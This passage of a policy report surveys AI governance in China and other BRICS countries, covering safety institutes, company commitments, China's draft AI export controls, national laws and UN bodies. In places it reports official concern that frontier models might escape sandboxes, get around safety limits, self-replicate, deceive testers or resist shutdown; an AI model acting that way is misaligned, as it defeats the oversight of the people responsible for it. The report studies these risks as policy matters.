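In version 3.0, TC260 covers deceptive models, runaway agents and automated cyberattacks under separate headings, and readers can assess those passages without accepting any claims about ideology. Defenders of the Chinese approach can therefore point out that the documents now address frontier risks separately. Enforcement supports their case less well, because the content duties are binding and most of the frontier ones are not. When a Chinese company reports that its model is "safe", the meaning of that claim depends on which tests the company ran.

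### Who does what

The China AI Safety and Development Association is the closest thing China has to a national AI safety institute. Leading Chinese institutions launched it around the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and presented it as China's counterpart to other countries' institutes, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). It is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and CAICT, and has mostly represented China in international discussions rather than testing models at home. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its emergence a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI but also identifies substantial domestic challenges ahead.

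The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) is a research institute supported by the city government and, despite its abbreviation, not a national institute. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences leads it. In November 2025, he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led a report for the World Internet Conference, a forum that the CAC organises. They proposed international emergency procedures for catastrophic risks, under which countries would suspend dangerous experiments and stop deploying a model. The official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI, which Concordia AI took as a sign that experts, not political leaders, were leading the discussion.

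The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory trains its own models and designs safety tests. In 2025, it and Concordia AI published a risk management framework for frontier AI. The framework sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. Both are similar to the capability thresholds that the BRICS leaders left out of their Rio statement, but neither is legally binding on developers.

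CAICT belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It helps write national standards, evaluates models and plays a central role in the companies' safety commitments. It can give official weight even to ideas that began in a university.

Concordia AI, with offices in Beijing and Singapore, advises on AI safety, monitors the risks of frontier models and reports on Chinese policy in English. Foreigners get much of what they know about the subject from its newsletter. Because it also works with several of the institutions it writes about, its reports are well informed but not fully independent.

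None of these bodies has the CAC's power to keep a service off the market.

### The companies' commitments

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed AI safety commitments in December 2024 through an industry alliance linked to CAICT. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support research on frontier safety.

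Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had already signed more demanding international commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Under these commitments, a company defines the level at which a model's risks become intolerable. If it cannot keep the risks below that level, it should not develop or deploy the model.

There seems to be no public account of which companies have kept which commitments, and Wang Zhiwei's admission suggests that outside testers could not yet provide one. In the autumn of 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) reported a new safety department at ByteDance, a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and steps by Moonshot to limit its Kimi model's help with cyberattacks. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, also reports that ByteDance expanded its safety testing. But these steps came nearly two years after the companies signed the commitments, while regulators were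 paying more attention to frontier risks, so the commitments may have had little influence on them.

### How seriously Beijing takes loss of control

In November 2025 CAICT published a report on AI safety that included a method for prioritizing risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology involved. Severe harms that current systems already cause get high priority. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority because they are likely but less severe. Loss of control of AGI gets "medium-low" priority because it would be very severe but is unlikely in the near term and depends on immature technology. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for it.

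This is sometimes a reasonable way to rank risks, but it works badly for a danger that might be hard to reverse once it becomes likely. The evidence behind the ranking has also changed. By CAICT's method, loss of control should rank higher as systems become more capable and incidents accumulate, and TC260 was citing such incidents less than a year later.

Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese writing, either. The general word, *shikong* (失控), can mean that a machine has stopped working as intended or that people can no longer manage it. An official who warns of *shikong* may therefore mean something much more ordinary than a superintelligent system.

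In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", according to the English summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026). He also asked countries to take the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI seriously, the same distinction that TC260 uses.

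Arcesati believes this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control specifically for AI. He had raised it at a Politburo study session in January, but in relation to future technologies in general. She thinks his mention of inherent risks may reflect concern about flaws in the models themselves, but doubts that it shows concern about alignment as the international safety community understands it. An essay published the day before in the Communist Party's main theory journal suggests a wider idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power.

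Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, also writing for DigiChina, focused more on the passage's placement. Chinese leaders used to leave safety for the end of a speech or mention it in a list, but Xi gave it a prominent place. In her view, Beijing treated the safety of foundation models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and became more interested as those models approached the frontier. She left open whether the change is sincere or a way to win trust abroad.

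On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, said that frontier models needed particular vigilance because they might escape from sandboxes (isolated environments for running software safely), get around safety limits and attack real systems outside. Her warning is better evidence of concern about alignment than Xi's speech because it describes specific behaviour by frontier models, so its meaning doesn't depend on how broadly one reads "control". Two weeks later, a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called for prompt safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports.

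The Chinese government has not accepted that AI risk is a reason to slow down. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked American laboratories in September to pace their work, the state newspaper China Daily called the idea a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium argues that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem (Trivium China Podcast: *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*). Meanwhile, the government has kept pushing companies to use AI throughout the economy.

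Loss of control has clearly become more important to Chinese officials since CAICT's report, but it is harder to say how much they would give up to prevent it. A rule that kept a profitable model off the market until it passed tests for deception or resistance to shutdown would be much stronger evidence of their commitment than another speech. The mandatory standard for agents could become such a rule, depending on what it requires.

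### The drafts of an AI law

The State Council, China's cabinet, announced plans for an AI law in 2023, but the legislature's plans have since become vaguer. In October 2025, lawmakers added a provision on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. This let them support the technology and call for better oversight without settling the disputes that a separate law would raise.

Legal scholars have drafted their own model laws. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led one of the two earlier model laws, argued in late 2025 that China's mixture of principles and low-level regulations is too fragmented. He also proposed that, once a general law is in place, the State Council should have the power to suspend the development or deployment of a particular high-risk technology. This legal "safety valve" could be used only under strict conditions, to prevent officials from abusing it.

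This goes further than the 2023 rules because the government could stop a company from building a system, not just from offering it to the public. Zhou accepts that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law now. More expert drafts appeared in autumn 2026, according to Concordia AI. They are scholars' proposals, which companies have no duty to follow.

### Export controls on AI

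On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them related to AI. Officials had been discussing the idea with companies since at least July, according to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026), which cites Reuters. The United States had restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 the month before.

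The draft would treat AI technologies as follows:

| Proposed treatment | Main AI technologies |
|---|---|
| Ban on export | Systems with strong abilities in cyberattack, escape from sandboxes or self-replication; models trained on "core data"; frontier agents for the military, core government work or critical infrastructure; especially accurate detection of cross-border deepfakes |
| Export with a licence | Frontier models, including their weights and source code; models trained on "important data"; other frontier agents; tools that find software vulnerabilities; AI chip designs and computing clusters |
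| No control | Use through an application programming interface (API), website, mobile app or online software service |

A model would count as frontier if it had at least two trillion parameters, used at least 10²⁶ computing operations in training, or ranked in the top ten of a recognised leaderboard. A model that qualified only by its ranking could therefore stop needing a licence just because competitors overtook it.

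The public could comment until 15 November, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). But the requirement that companies register exports of any of the 40 technologies beforehand took effect immediately, and it includes exports already under way. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no precedent for this requirement in earlier revisions of the list and suggests that Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license.

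It is unclear how much of this is about safety. The ban on exporting systems that can escape sandboxes or copy themselves covers abilities that safety researchers also fear, but it does not stop a Chinese company from building such a system or using it in China. The controls on chip designs and on models trained on sensitive data seem aimed more at protecting national security and know-how. In July, before the draft existed, Arcesati wondered whether talk of export restrictions came from worry about alignment or from fear of leaks.

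The effect on open-weight models depends largely on how officials grant licences. The ministries propose "automatic licensing" for some exports, which Colville says could be little more than paperwork or a new way to control the open-source industry. Concordia AI believes the controls will not end open-weight releases. Xi had also promised in July to encourage open source, and Chinese companies have gained much of their international following through open-source releases.

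If licences became hard to get, businesses in India and other BRICS+ countries that build on Chinese models could still use the best models through an API. However, the supplier would keep the weights and could change the model or cut off access.

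## How do the other BRICS members govern AI?

None of the other ten BRICS members (counting Saudi Arabia) regulates AI as closely as China does. Russia seems to be the only one with a national law devoted to AI, and that law sets no penalties. Brazil's Congress has been working on a much stricter bill since 2023. The other eight rely mostly on strategies, ethics guidelines and data protection laws. Two partner countries, Kazakhstan and Vietnam, have gone further than most members by bringing broad AI laws into force in early 2026.

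Useful questions about each country are whether it has binding AI law, who enforces it, whether a public body tests advanced models, and whether officials mention severe or long-term risks such as loss of control.

### India

The Indian government has decided not to write a separate AI law for now. In November 2025 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published the non-binding *India AI Governance Guidelines*. The drafting committee, led by Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, concluded that existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer rights and crime cover most of the risks, and that the government should amend them where there are gaps.

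Liability is one such gap. Indian law shields "intermediaries", such as social networks, from liability for what their users post, but it is unclear whether a company whose chatbot writes the text should have the same protection. The committee is generally permissive, and one of its seven principles is "innovation over restraint".

Two sets of binding rules in India affect AI more directly. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 governs how companies use personal data, including for training models, and a Data Protection Board can impose fines. The government issued the detailed rules in November 2025 and is phasing them in over 18 months. In February 2026 the IT ministry changed its rules for online platforms, which must now label AI-generated content that could pass for real and remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order, down from 36. As in China, the binding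 duties mostly concern data and visible content, not a model's capabilities.

Ravindran's committee lists loss of control among the main types of AI risk, along with malicious use, discrimination and threats to national security. It recommends human oversight in sensitive sectors, a national database of AI incidents, and a group of ministries and regulators to coordinate policy.

India's IT ministry announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. The institute has no power to keep a model off the market. It follows a "hub and spoke" design, in which a central office coordinates work at partner universities, companies and public bodies. The government does not seem to have published a headcount, and one would be hard to define because most of the researchers work for the partners.

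The institute's public output up to early 2026 consisted mainly of the projects it supports. The ministry chose eight of them in 2024, before the institute existed, including work at IIT Jodhpur on machine unlearning (removing the effect of particular data from a trained model). It added five in 2025, among them tools for detecting deepfakes and a study of gender bias in language models for farmers. The project closest to the work of Britain's institute, also from 2025, is a tool for attacking and evaluating language models. No Indian body seems to have published a test of whether a frontier model would deceive its operators or help someone make a weapon.

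The Indian government launched a set of voluntary commitments for companies at its AI summit in February 2026, but they don't fill this gap because they don't cover dangerous capabilities. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic signed them, along with Indian companies. According to Jiang, the signatories promised to publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to evaluate their models better in under-represented languages.

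India's government has put far more effort into computing power. Jiang puts the budget of the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme, at about $1.25 billion. The minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced in February that India would add 20,000 graphics processors to a public pool of 38,000. He also believes that moderate-sized models are enough for the vast majority of uses. He may be right about what India should build, but this is a weaker reason not to test frontier models, because very many Indians already use foreign ones.

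### Brazil

Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, would be the strictest AI law in BRICS outside China. The Senate approved it in December 2024. Like the European Union's AI Act, it sorts systems by risk:

- **Excessive risk**: the bill bans these uses, which include social scoring by public authorities and predicting that someone will commit a crime from their personality traits.
- **High risk**: companies may use AI for purposes such as hiring, university admissions, medical diagnosis and running critical infrastructure, but they must assess its impact, keep records and allow human review.
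- **Other systems**: these have lighter duties, mostly about transparency.

The bill also sets separate duties for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". Before releasing one, the developer would have to document the tests it ran and the risks it could not remove. Companies would have to report serious incidents. The senators defined systemic risk mainly in terms of significant harm to fundamental rights, so loss of control is not an explicit category. A model that escaped its operators and disrupted a hospital would probably still qualify. The data protection authority, the ANPD, would coordinate enforcement with sector regulators, and fines could reach R$50 million or 2% of a company's revenue for each violation.

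The testing duty would make Brazil unusual. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) compared rules in economies, including Brazil, that matter to AI but have no frontier developer of their own. They found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law as of 30 July 2026. Outside the European Union, none of the twenty jurisdictions imposed a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. They explain that such a duty is difficult to impose because these governments have to regulate models built abroad by companies they cannot license or tax.

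The bill also contains strict copyright rules. Developers would have to publish a summary of the copyrighted works they used and pay the rights holders, who could refuse permission for commercial uses, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil’s AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026). Non-commercial research by universities, libraries and similar bodies would be exempt. The BRICS leaders asked for fair payment in their 2025 Rio statement, and the bill would be one of the few cases of a member turning a line of that statement into law.

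Brazil's AI bill was still not law in December 2026. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, received it in March 2025 and gave it to a special committee. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote in June 2026 because the deputies were still drafting their version and he wanted an agreement with the Senate first. In July, Congress put the vote off until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 5 November the committee was still waiting for the opinion of its rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, and had no date for a vote.

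Ribeiro, the deputy who will write the Chamber's text of the bill, spoke about it at a conference in Brasília on 11 November. He thinks conventional legislation can't keep up with AI and wants a law that officials can update often, as Correio Braziliense's *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro* (2026) reported. He also pointed out that leaders of large AI companies, including American ones, have expressed concern about the risk of losing control. It is hard to say whether he will add anything about this risk to the text.

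The Chamber can pass contested technology laws. On 3 December it approved a bill on competition in digital markets by 311 votes to 160, according to *Câmara aprova projeto para regular concorrência em mercados digitais* (2026). That bill applies only to companies with revenue of at least R$5 billion in Brazil and R$50 billion worldwide. The AI bill would also affect banks, hospitals, employers and publishers, so more groups have a reason to ask for changes. Deputies have already attached about 40 related bills to it.

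If the Chamber amended the AI bill, it would go back to the Senate. According to The Rio Times, most of the law would take effect 730 days after publication. Even if the president signed it in early 2027, most of its duties would not apply until early 2029.

Until then, Brazil relies on older laws. The ANPD enforces the general data protection law, and the electoral court restricts AI-generated content in campaigns. Startupi called the court's requirements for 2026 immediate and severe. No Brazilian public body seems to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities. The bill would leave this testing mainly to developers, and officials would need enough expertise to judge their reports.

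### Russia

President Vladimir Putin approved Russia's national AI strategy in 2019 and revised it in 2024. Large Russian companies, including Sber and Yandex, signed a voluntary code of AI ethics in October 2021. Most of the code covers familiar subjects such as discrimination and transparency, but one clause is about the "recursive self-improvement" of AI systems. The code encourages signatories to cooperate in preventing threats from "strong" AI, roughly what others call AGI, and is meant to keep the use of such systems under state control. This is more specific than anything in the BRICS leaders' statement on long-term risks, which came nearly four years later. But the code has no enforcement mechanism, and state control over the use of such a system would not by itself make the system's behavior controllable.

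Russia's first permanent AI law is Federal Law 243-FZ of 26 July 2026. The Duma, the lower house of parliament, had finished voting on it by 9 July (Melnikova, 2026, *Госдума приняла закон о регулировании ИИ-технологий. Что нужно знать*). The law has been in force since 1 September, according to MirTesen's *Закон об ИИ в России*, and some provisions start on 1 March 2027.

The law covers "large foundation models" with at least one billion parameters. This is a low threshold, since a model of that size can run on a phone. China's draft export controls would set the threshold for a frontier model at two trillion parameters, 2,000 times as high.

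The law is mainly about supporting the industry. According to Klerk.ru's *Законодательное регулирование ИИ*, Russian developers can seek "sovereign" or "national" status for a model. Those who get it receive state support and government data for training, and they may train on publicly available works without paying the authors or getting their consent. In return, they must meet the criteria for that status, take safety measures and keep technical documentation.

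The law places no new duties on companies that only use AI. Online services must give users a way to label AI-generated audio and video, but users can choose whether to label it. The law contains no penalties, and it does not ban deepfakes or foreign models, create a right to a human decision, or settle who is liable when an AI system causes harm.

Russia's AI rules could still become stricter through later decrees. The government can choose fields in which organisations may use only sovereign or national models, and it can set risk-prevention requirements for particular industries. A Chinese company's model would presumably not qualify for either status, so the rule could shut out a BRICS partner as well as American suppliers. The bill that passed its first reading put the digital ministry in charge and cited technological independence and the preservation of "traditional Russian spiritual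 and moral values" as reasons for supporting Russian models, the Moscow news agency's *Госдума одобрила законопроект о поддержке развития ИИ* reported. The bill also allowed separate rules for defence, policing and counter-terrorism.

Legislators are working on some of the gaps. Pavel Krasheninnikov, who chairs the Duma's committee on state-building and legislation, said in October that he might introduce a bill by the end of 2026 to protect authors whose work AI systems use. He also wanted rules on liability for harm, according to Interfax's *В Госдуму внесут законопроект о взаимодействии ИИ с естественным интеллектом* (2026). By November he was aiming to have the copyright rules ready by 1 March 2027, according to URBC's *В Госдуме готовят законопроект об авторском праве при использовании искусственного интеллекта* (2026).

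Russia has public research on AI security. The Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences runs a centre for "trusted" AI, which works on defending machine-learning systems against attack and finding flaws in their underlying software. This work helps protect against hackers, but it doesn't check whether a model itself behaves deceptively, and no Russian agency seems to publish such tests.

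### South Africa

South Africa published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026 and withdrew it 16 days later, after News24 found that several academic sources in the draft's reference list did not exist. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, confirmed this after an internal inquiry and said the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility" of the draft, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reported that the Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June. A notice dated 12 June made it formal, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026).

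Malatsi later said that his office had examined the substance of the draft closely but assumed the references were correct. He called them AI hallucinations, meaning false information that a language model presents as fact, and he objected to officials using AI without declaring it (*'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (2026)). The World Bank left South Africa off its map of economies with a national AI strategy because of the withdrawal.

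The government has since appointed a panel of seven independent experts under Benjamin Rosman, an AI researcher at the University of the Witwatersrand. A separate team of officials, including some from the Presidency and the State Security Agency, is writing the new text. The team had until 30 November to give the minister a draft, and the department wants to take the draft to the Cabinet by March 2027, iAfrica reports in *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*. The Cabinet would then publish it for comment, but the department has given no date for final approval. The discussions so far have focused on computing power, data and models that handle South Africa's official languages.

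Some in Parliament want a law rather than a policy. In November Khanyisani Xulu, a researcher for the communications committee, proposed an AI Act that would ban some uses, regulate others according to risk and keep people "in command" of significant decisions. The Act would also require the outputs of high-impact systems to be explainable, and independent auditors would check this, iAfrica reports in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*. Existing regulators would coordinate through a forum, with no new agency.

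The requirement to show how a system reached an output is the most ambitious part of Xulu's proposal, and probably the hardest to carry out. A bank can explain a simple credit-scoring formula, but nobody can yet fully explain why a large language model produced a particular sentence, and the model's own explanation may be inaccurate. Some MPs doubted that auditors could examine such complex systems at all. The committee has not adopted the proposal.

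For now, South Africa's main binding law is the Protection of Personal Information Act of 2013, which the Information Regulator enforces and which limits purely automated decisions about people. There seems to be no public testing of advanced models. The withdrawn draft included a principle of "intergenerational equity", meaning that AI should serve the well-being of future as well as current generations. This principle addresses the long term, but not necessarily the risk of catastrophe.

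### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The UAE and Saudi Arabia build AI with state money and regulate it lightly. In the UAE, the government's Technology Innovation Institute develops the Falcon models, and the AI company G42 has close ties to Abu Dhabi's rulers. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, a company founded in 2025 to build data centres and models.

Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens (2025), in *AI Governance in the GCC States*, studied the national AI strategies of the six Gulf monarchies and related documents up to January 2025. They call the common approach "soft regulation", because the governments rely on strategies and ethical principles instead of binding AI rules. This lets companies introduce new products quickly, but Albous and colleagues think ethical standards may be hard to enforce and could amount to "ethicswashing", in which lofty principles make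 up for weak rules. All six countries had accepted UNESCO's non-binding recommendation on AI ethics, but none had joined the Council of Europe's binding AI treaty.

Both countries do have binding data protection laws, passed in 2021, and have published guidance on deepfakes. Saudi Arabia also drafted a Global AI Hub Law in 2025 that would let foreign governments and companies keep data in Saudi data centres under another country's law. This would make the kingdom a more attractive place to store data.

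The Saudi Data and AI Authority has a conflict of interest. It enforces the data protection law, publishes the country's AI ethics principles and promotes the industry. It also developed ALLaM, the national Arabic language model that Humain later took over. It therefore has less reason than an independent tester would to criticise a national model in public.

Emirati companies address severe AI risks more than Emirati law does. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute both signed the international safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, as did the Chinese company Zhipu. In 2025 G42 published a framework for frontier AI that focuses on the danger of models helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The company would evaluate its models for these abilities and add safeguards as they approached set thresholds. This is much closer to the practice of the main Western laboratories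 than anything in the BRICS texts, but G42 wrote the rules for itself and can change them.

The strictest outside limits on Emirati AI may come from the United States. When Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42 in 2024, the Biden administration required G42 to remove equipment from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, according to Jiang. Such conditions are designed to protect American technology from China, not to make Emirati models safe. A company could meet all of them and still build a model that helps someone plan an attack.

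### Indonesia, Egypt, Ethiopia and Iran

The other four members have published strategies and some guidance but little binding AI law. Most of the details here come from Jiang.

**Indonesia** has a 2022 data protection law, an AI strategy for 2020 to 2045, a ministerial circular on AI ethics and a 2025 white paper for a national roadmap. It is building cloud and data centres with both Microsoft and Alibaba Cloud, so it is not relying on only one side of the US-China rivalry.

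**Egypt** has written more guidance than most. Its National Council for AI published a first strategy in 2021 and a second in January 2025, which aims to create over 250 AI start-ups by 2030. The government also has a charter for responsible AI, separate guidelines on generative AI and a data protection law from 2020. In 2026 Egypt launched a national language model called Karnak, which a South African official cited as an example of other African countries moving faster than hers.

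**Ethiopia** adopted a national AI policy in June 2024, the same year as its first general data protection law. The Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute is mainly a development agency, not a safety institute. It promotes AI and works with the agriculture ministry on using satellite and drone images to predict harvests and find crop diseases.

**Iran** adopted a national AI document in 2024 and set up a national AI organisation that reported to the president. Iran has no comprehensive data protection law, but it requires important industries to store their data inside the country. Sanctions have pushed it to use domestic technology and to work with Russian researchers on models.

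None of the four seems to have a public body that tests advanced models. Jiang's survey found that ethics guidelines across BRICS mostly deal with fairness, liability, transparency, and robustness and safety. These principles would cover a medical system that works badly for women, but they give officials little to use against a model that hides its abilities.

The table compares the ten countries as of December 2026.

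| Country | Main AI documents | Binding law specific to AI | Main enforcer | Public tests of advanced models | Severe or long-term risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Strategy 2018; guidelines 2025 | Labelling rules, 2026 | IT ministry; Data Protection Board | Institute since 2025; no published frontier tests known | Loss of control, in guidelines |
| Brazil | AI plan 2024; bill 2338/2023 | Election rules only; bill pending | ANPD; electoral court | None known | "Systemic risk", in bill |
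| Russia | Strategy 2019, revised 2024; ethics code 2021 | Law 243-FZ, 2026, without penalties | Digital ministry | None known | "Strong" AI, in ethics code |
| South Africa | Framework 2024; draft policy withdrawn 2026 | None | Information Regulator | None known | Future generations, in withdrawn draft |
| UAE | Strategy 2017 | None at federal level | Data and sector regulators | None known | In company frameworks |
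| Saudi Arabia | Strategy 2020 | None; hub law drafted 2025 | Data and AI Authority | None known | Not a main theme |
| Indonesia | Strategy 2020; roadmap 2025 | None | Digital ministry | None known | Not a main theme |
| Egypt | Strategies 2021 and 2025 | None | Data protection centre | None known | Not a main theme |
| Ethiopia | Policy 2024 | None | Communications Authority | None known | Not a main theme |
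| Iran | National document 2024 | None known | Central government | None known | Not a main theme |

### Why a common BRICS rulebook is unlikely

In July 2026, Jiang and his team at Fudan University published the most detailed study of what divides the BRICS members on AI, for the World AI Conference in Shanghai. They want BRICS to cooperate more, and they see Western countries as suppressing the group's development. Their long list of differences is more convincing because it counts against the cooperation they want.

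The members differ widely in internet access and innovation. About 25% of Ethiopians use the internet, compared with nearly everyone in the UAE and just over half of Indians. China ranked 11th in the 2024 Global Innovation Index and was the only middle-income economy in the top 30. A rule requiring companies to hire auditors and keep detailed records might be affordable for a large company in Shanghai or Abu Dhabi but could stop a small firm in Addis Ababa from using AI at all.

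Their strategies differ too. Brazil wants to speak for the Global South and South Africa for Africa. India wants to lead in technology without depending on any large power. Russia wants to write rules for a "multipolar" world. These ambitions overlap. Several governments would like to lead the group, but they would have to share its rules.

Differences in legislation, especially on data, are another obstacle. Suppose hospitals in Brazil and Russia wanted to train a diagnostic model on patient records from both countries. Russian law requires citizens' data to be first collected and stored in Russia, and the regulator, Roskomnadzor, has to approve transfers abroad. Brazil allows transfers under certain legal safeguards. The hospitals could train the model in Russia, but then Russian authorities could access Brazilian patients' records. They could also keep the records in their home countries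 and exchange only model updates, which is technically harder. A common BRICS rule on data would require at least one government to change its law.

The members' unequal dependence on Western technology also divides them. In Jiang's grouping, India and the Gulf states want to keep their access, Russia and Iran have lost most of theirs, and Brazil, South Africa and Egypt fall in between and are looking for alternatives. Russia sees BRICS partly as a way around Western restrictions and would like members to share domestically made chips, but the UAE could lose its supply of American chips if it took part.

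American policy has treated the members differently as well. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that divided the world into three tiers for access to advanced chips. China, Russia and Iran were in the most restricted tier, and most other BRICS members were in the middle one. The Trump administration revoked the rule in May 2025, but governments that had hoped for better access still have a reason to avoid looking like part of a bloc with the most restricted countries.

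The members all support "sovereignty", but each means something different by it. According to Jiang, Brazil emphasises control over data while allowing it to move abroad under agreements. India emphasises its own computing power, and Russia wants domestic technology at every level from chips to models. South Africa includes citizens' rights to take part in decisions and hold institutions accountable. Saudi Arabia and the UAE connect sovereignty with "green" computing power, and Saudi Arabia integrates renewable energy into the power supply for its AI data centres. These differences help explain why the BRICS leaders could praise digital sovereignty in Rio without agreeing on what a law to protect it would contain.

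The study contains some errors. Its table of strategies still lists South Africa's draft policy, which the minister had withdrawn three months earlier. It says a 2024 Brazilian regulation is about AI security incidents, but the regulation is about personal data breaches in general. It puts India's public pool of processors at 38,000 in one place and about 18,000 in another. These errors don't change the general picture, which the Russian law and the Brazilian bill support, but they are a reason not to rely on the study alone for any particular rule.

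After listing these differences, Jiang recommends that BRICS create a committee for strategic dialogue on AI, common methods for auditing algorithms, guidelines for certifying the security of AI systems, a platform for members to recognise one another's data rules, and a network of shared computing centres. He also proposes joint research on common standards, with cross-border data, deepfakes and "the risks of AI losing control" as priorities. The BRICS leaders did not mention loss of control in their 2025 statement.

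The optimism is hard to justify for the programme as a whole. The study gives no cost or timetable for it, and much of it would put China at the centre. Common audits would use Chinese technology for explaining algorithms, officials would train at seminars modelled on China's, and some infrastructure would come through the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of investment abroad. India has refused to join that initiative for years, and BRICS needs India's consent for any joint decision. China has the most experience and money to offer, but a government that wants to avoid dependence on America may not want to rely on China instead.

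He partly recognises the problem. He recommends different levels of cooperation for different members, so that the Gulf states could keep their Western suppliers and work with BRICS only in "non-sensitive" areas. This is more realistic than a single rulebook, but advanced chips and frontier models are among the most sensitive areas, so the arrangement would probably leave out the systems that pose the greatest risks.

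A safety rulebook would also need people who can apply it. For Brazil to accept an Indian or Russian certificate that a model is safe, India or Russia must be able to test the model well, and Brazilian officials must be able to judge the results. Apart from China, hardly any member has shown it can do this for advanced models. If the members adopted common certification soon, they would therefore have to rely mostly on tests done by China or by the developers themselves.

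Smaller agreements would be easier. Jiang suggests that regulators share enforcement cases and technical standards, which would not require changing any laws. They could also agree on a common form for reporting serious AI incidents, so that if an AI agent broke into a bank's systems in São Paulo, regulators in Delhi and Johannesburg could quickly check whether companies there were using the same model.

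## Which international bodies do these countries want to govern AI?

The BRICS governments agreed in Rio that the UN should be at the centre of AI governance. Most have also signed the agreement to set up WAICO, the Shanghai-based AI organisation, and India hosted the 2026 summit in the AI series that Britain began. Few governments treat these options as mutually exclusive. Kenya, for instance, helped found a US-backed network of AI safety institutes and was among the first countries to sign the WAICO agreement.

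### What the United Nations has set up

In the Pact for the Future of September 2024, UN members decided to create a scientific panel on AI and to hold regular talks on how to govern it. The General Assembly set the terms for both in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals, not government delegates. The Secretary-General nominates them and the Assembly appoints them, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. One member is Balaraman Ravindran, who led the drafting of India's AI guidelines. The panel reviews existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and publishes a yearly summary meant to inform policy without prescribing it. If governments disagree about whether current models can deceive their testers, the panel can tell them what published experiments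 have found, but it can't make laboratories hand over their results.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civic groups. The UN General Assembly scheduled the first session for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Each session ends with a non-binding summary by the co-chairs. The Dialogue and the UN's scientific panel on AI deal only with civilian AI, as does the BRICS leaders' Rio statement.

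The appointments to the panel were more contentious than its creation. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the 40 nominees by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Russia and China voted in favour, but many American allies did too, which makes the vote weak evidence that BRICS members coordinate their positions.

The panel's most substantial product in its first year seems to be its preliminary report of July 2026. In the summary, the members promise to assess the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism. They call the potential benefits of AI enormous and say that careful use could help with the UN's development goals and the health sciences. The panel probably needs to produce a balanced survey to win the trust of 193 governments. Governments will need another source for warnings about particular new models, because published research tends to lag behind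 the newest systems.

### A proposal for a stronger UN role

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) contains a much more ambitious plan for the UN. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led the report, with contributors from Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese branch of the BRICS Institute of Future Networks, as well as academics from Brazil, Russia, Britain and Germany. The writing group worked at institutions in China.

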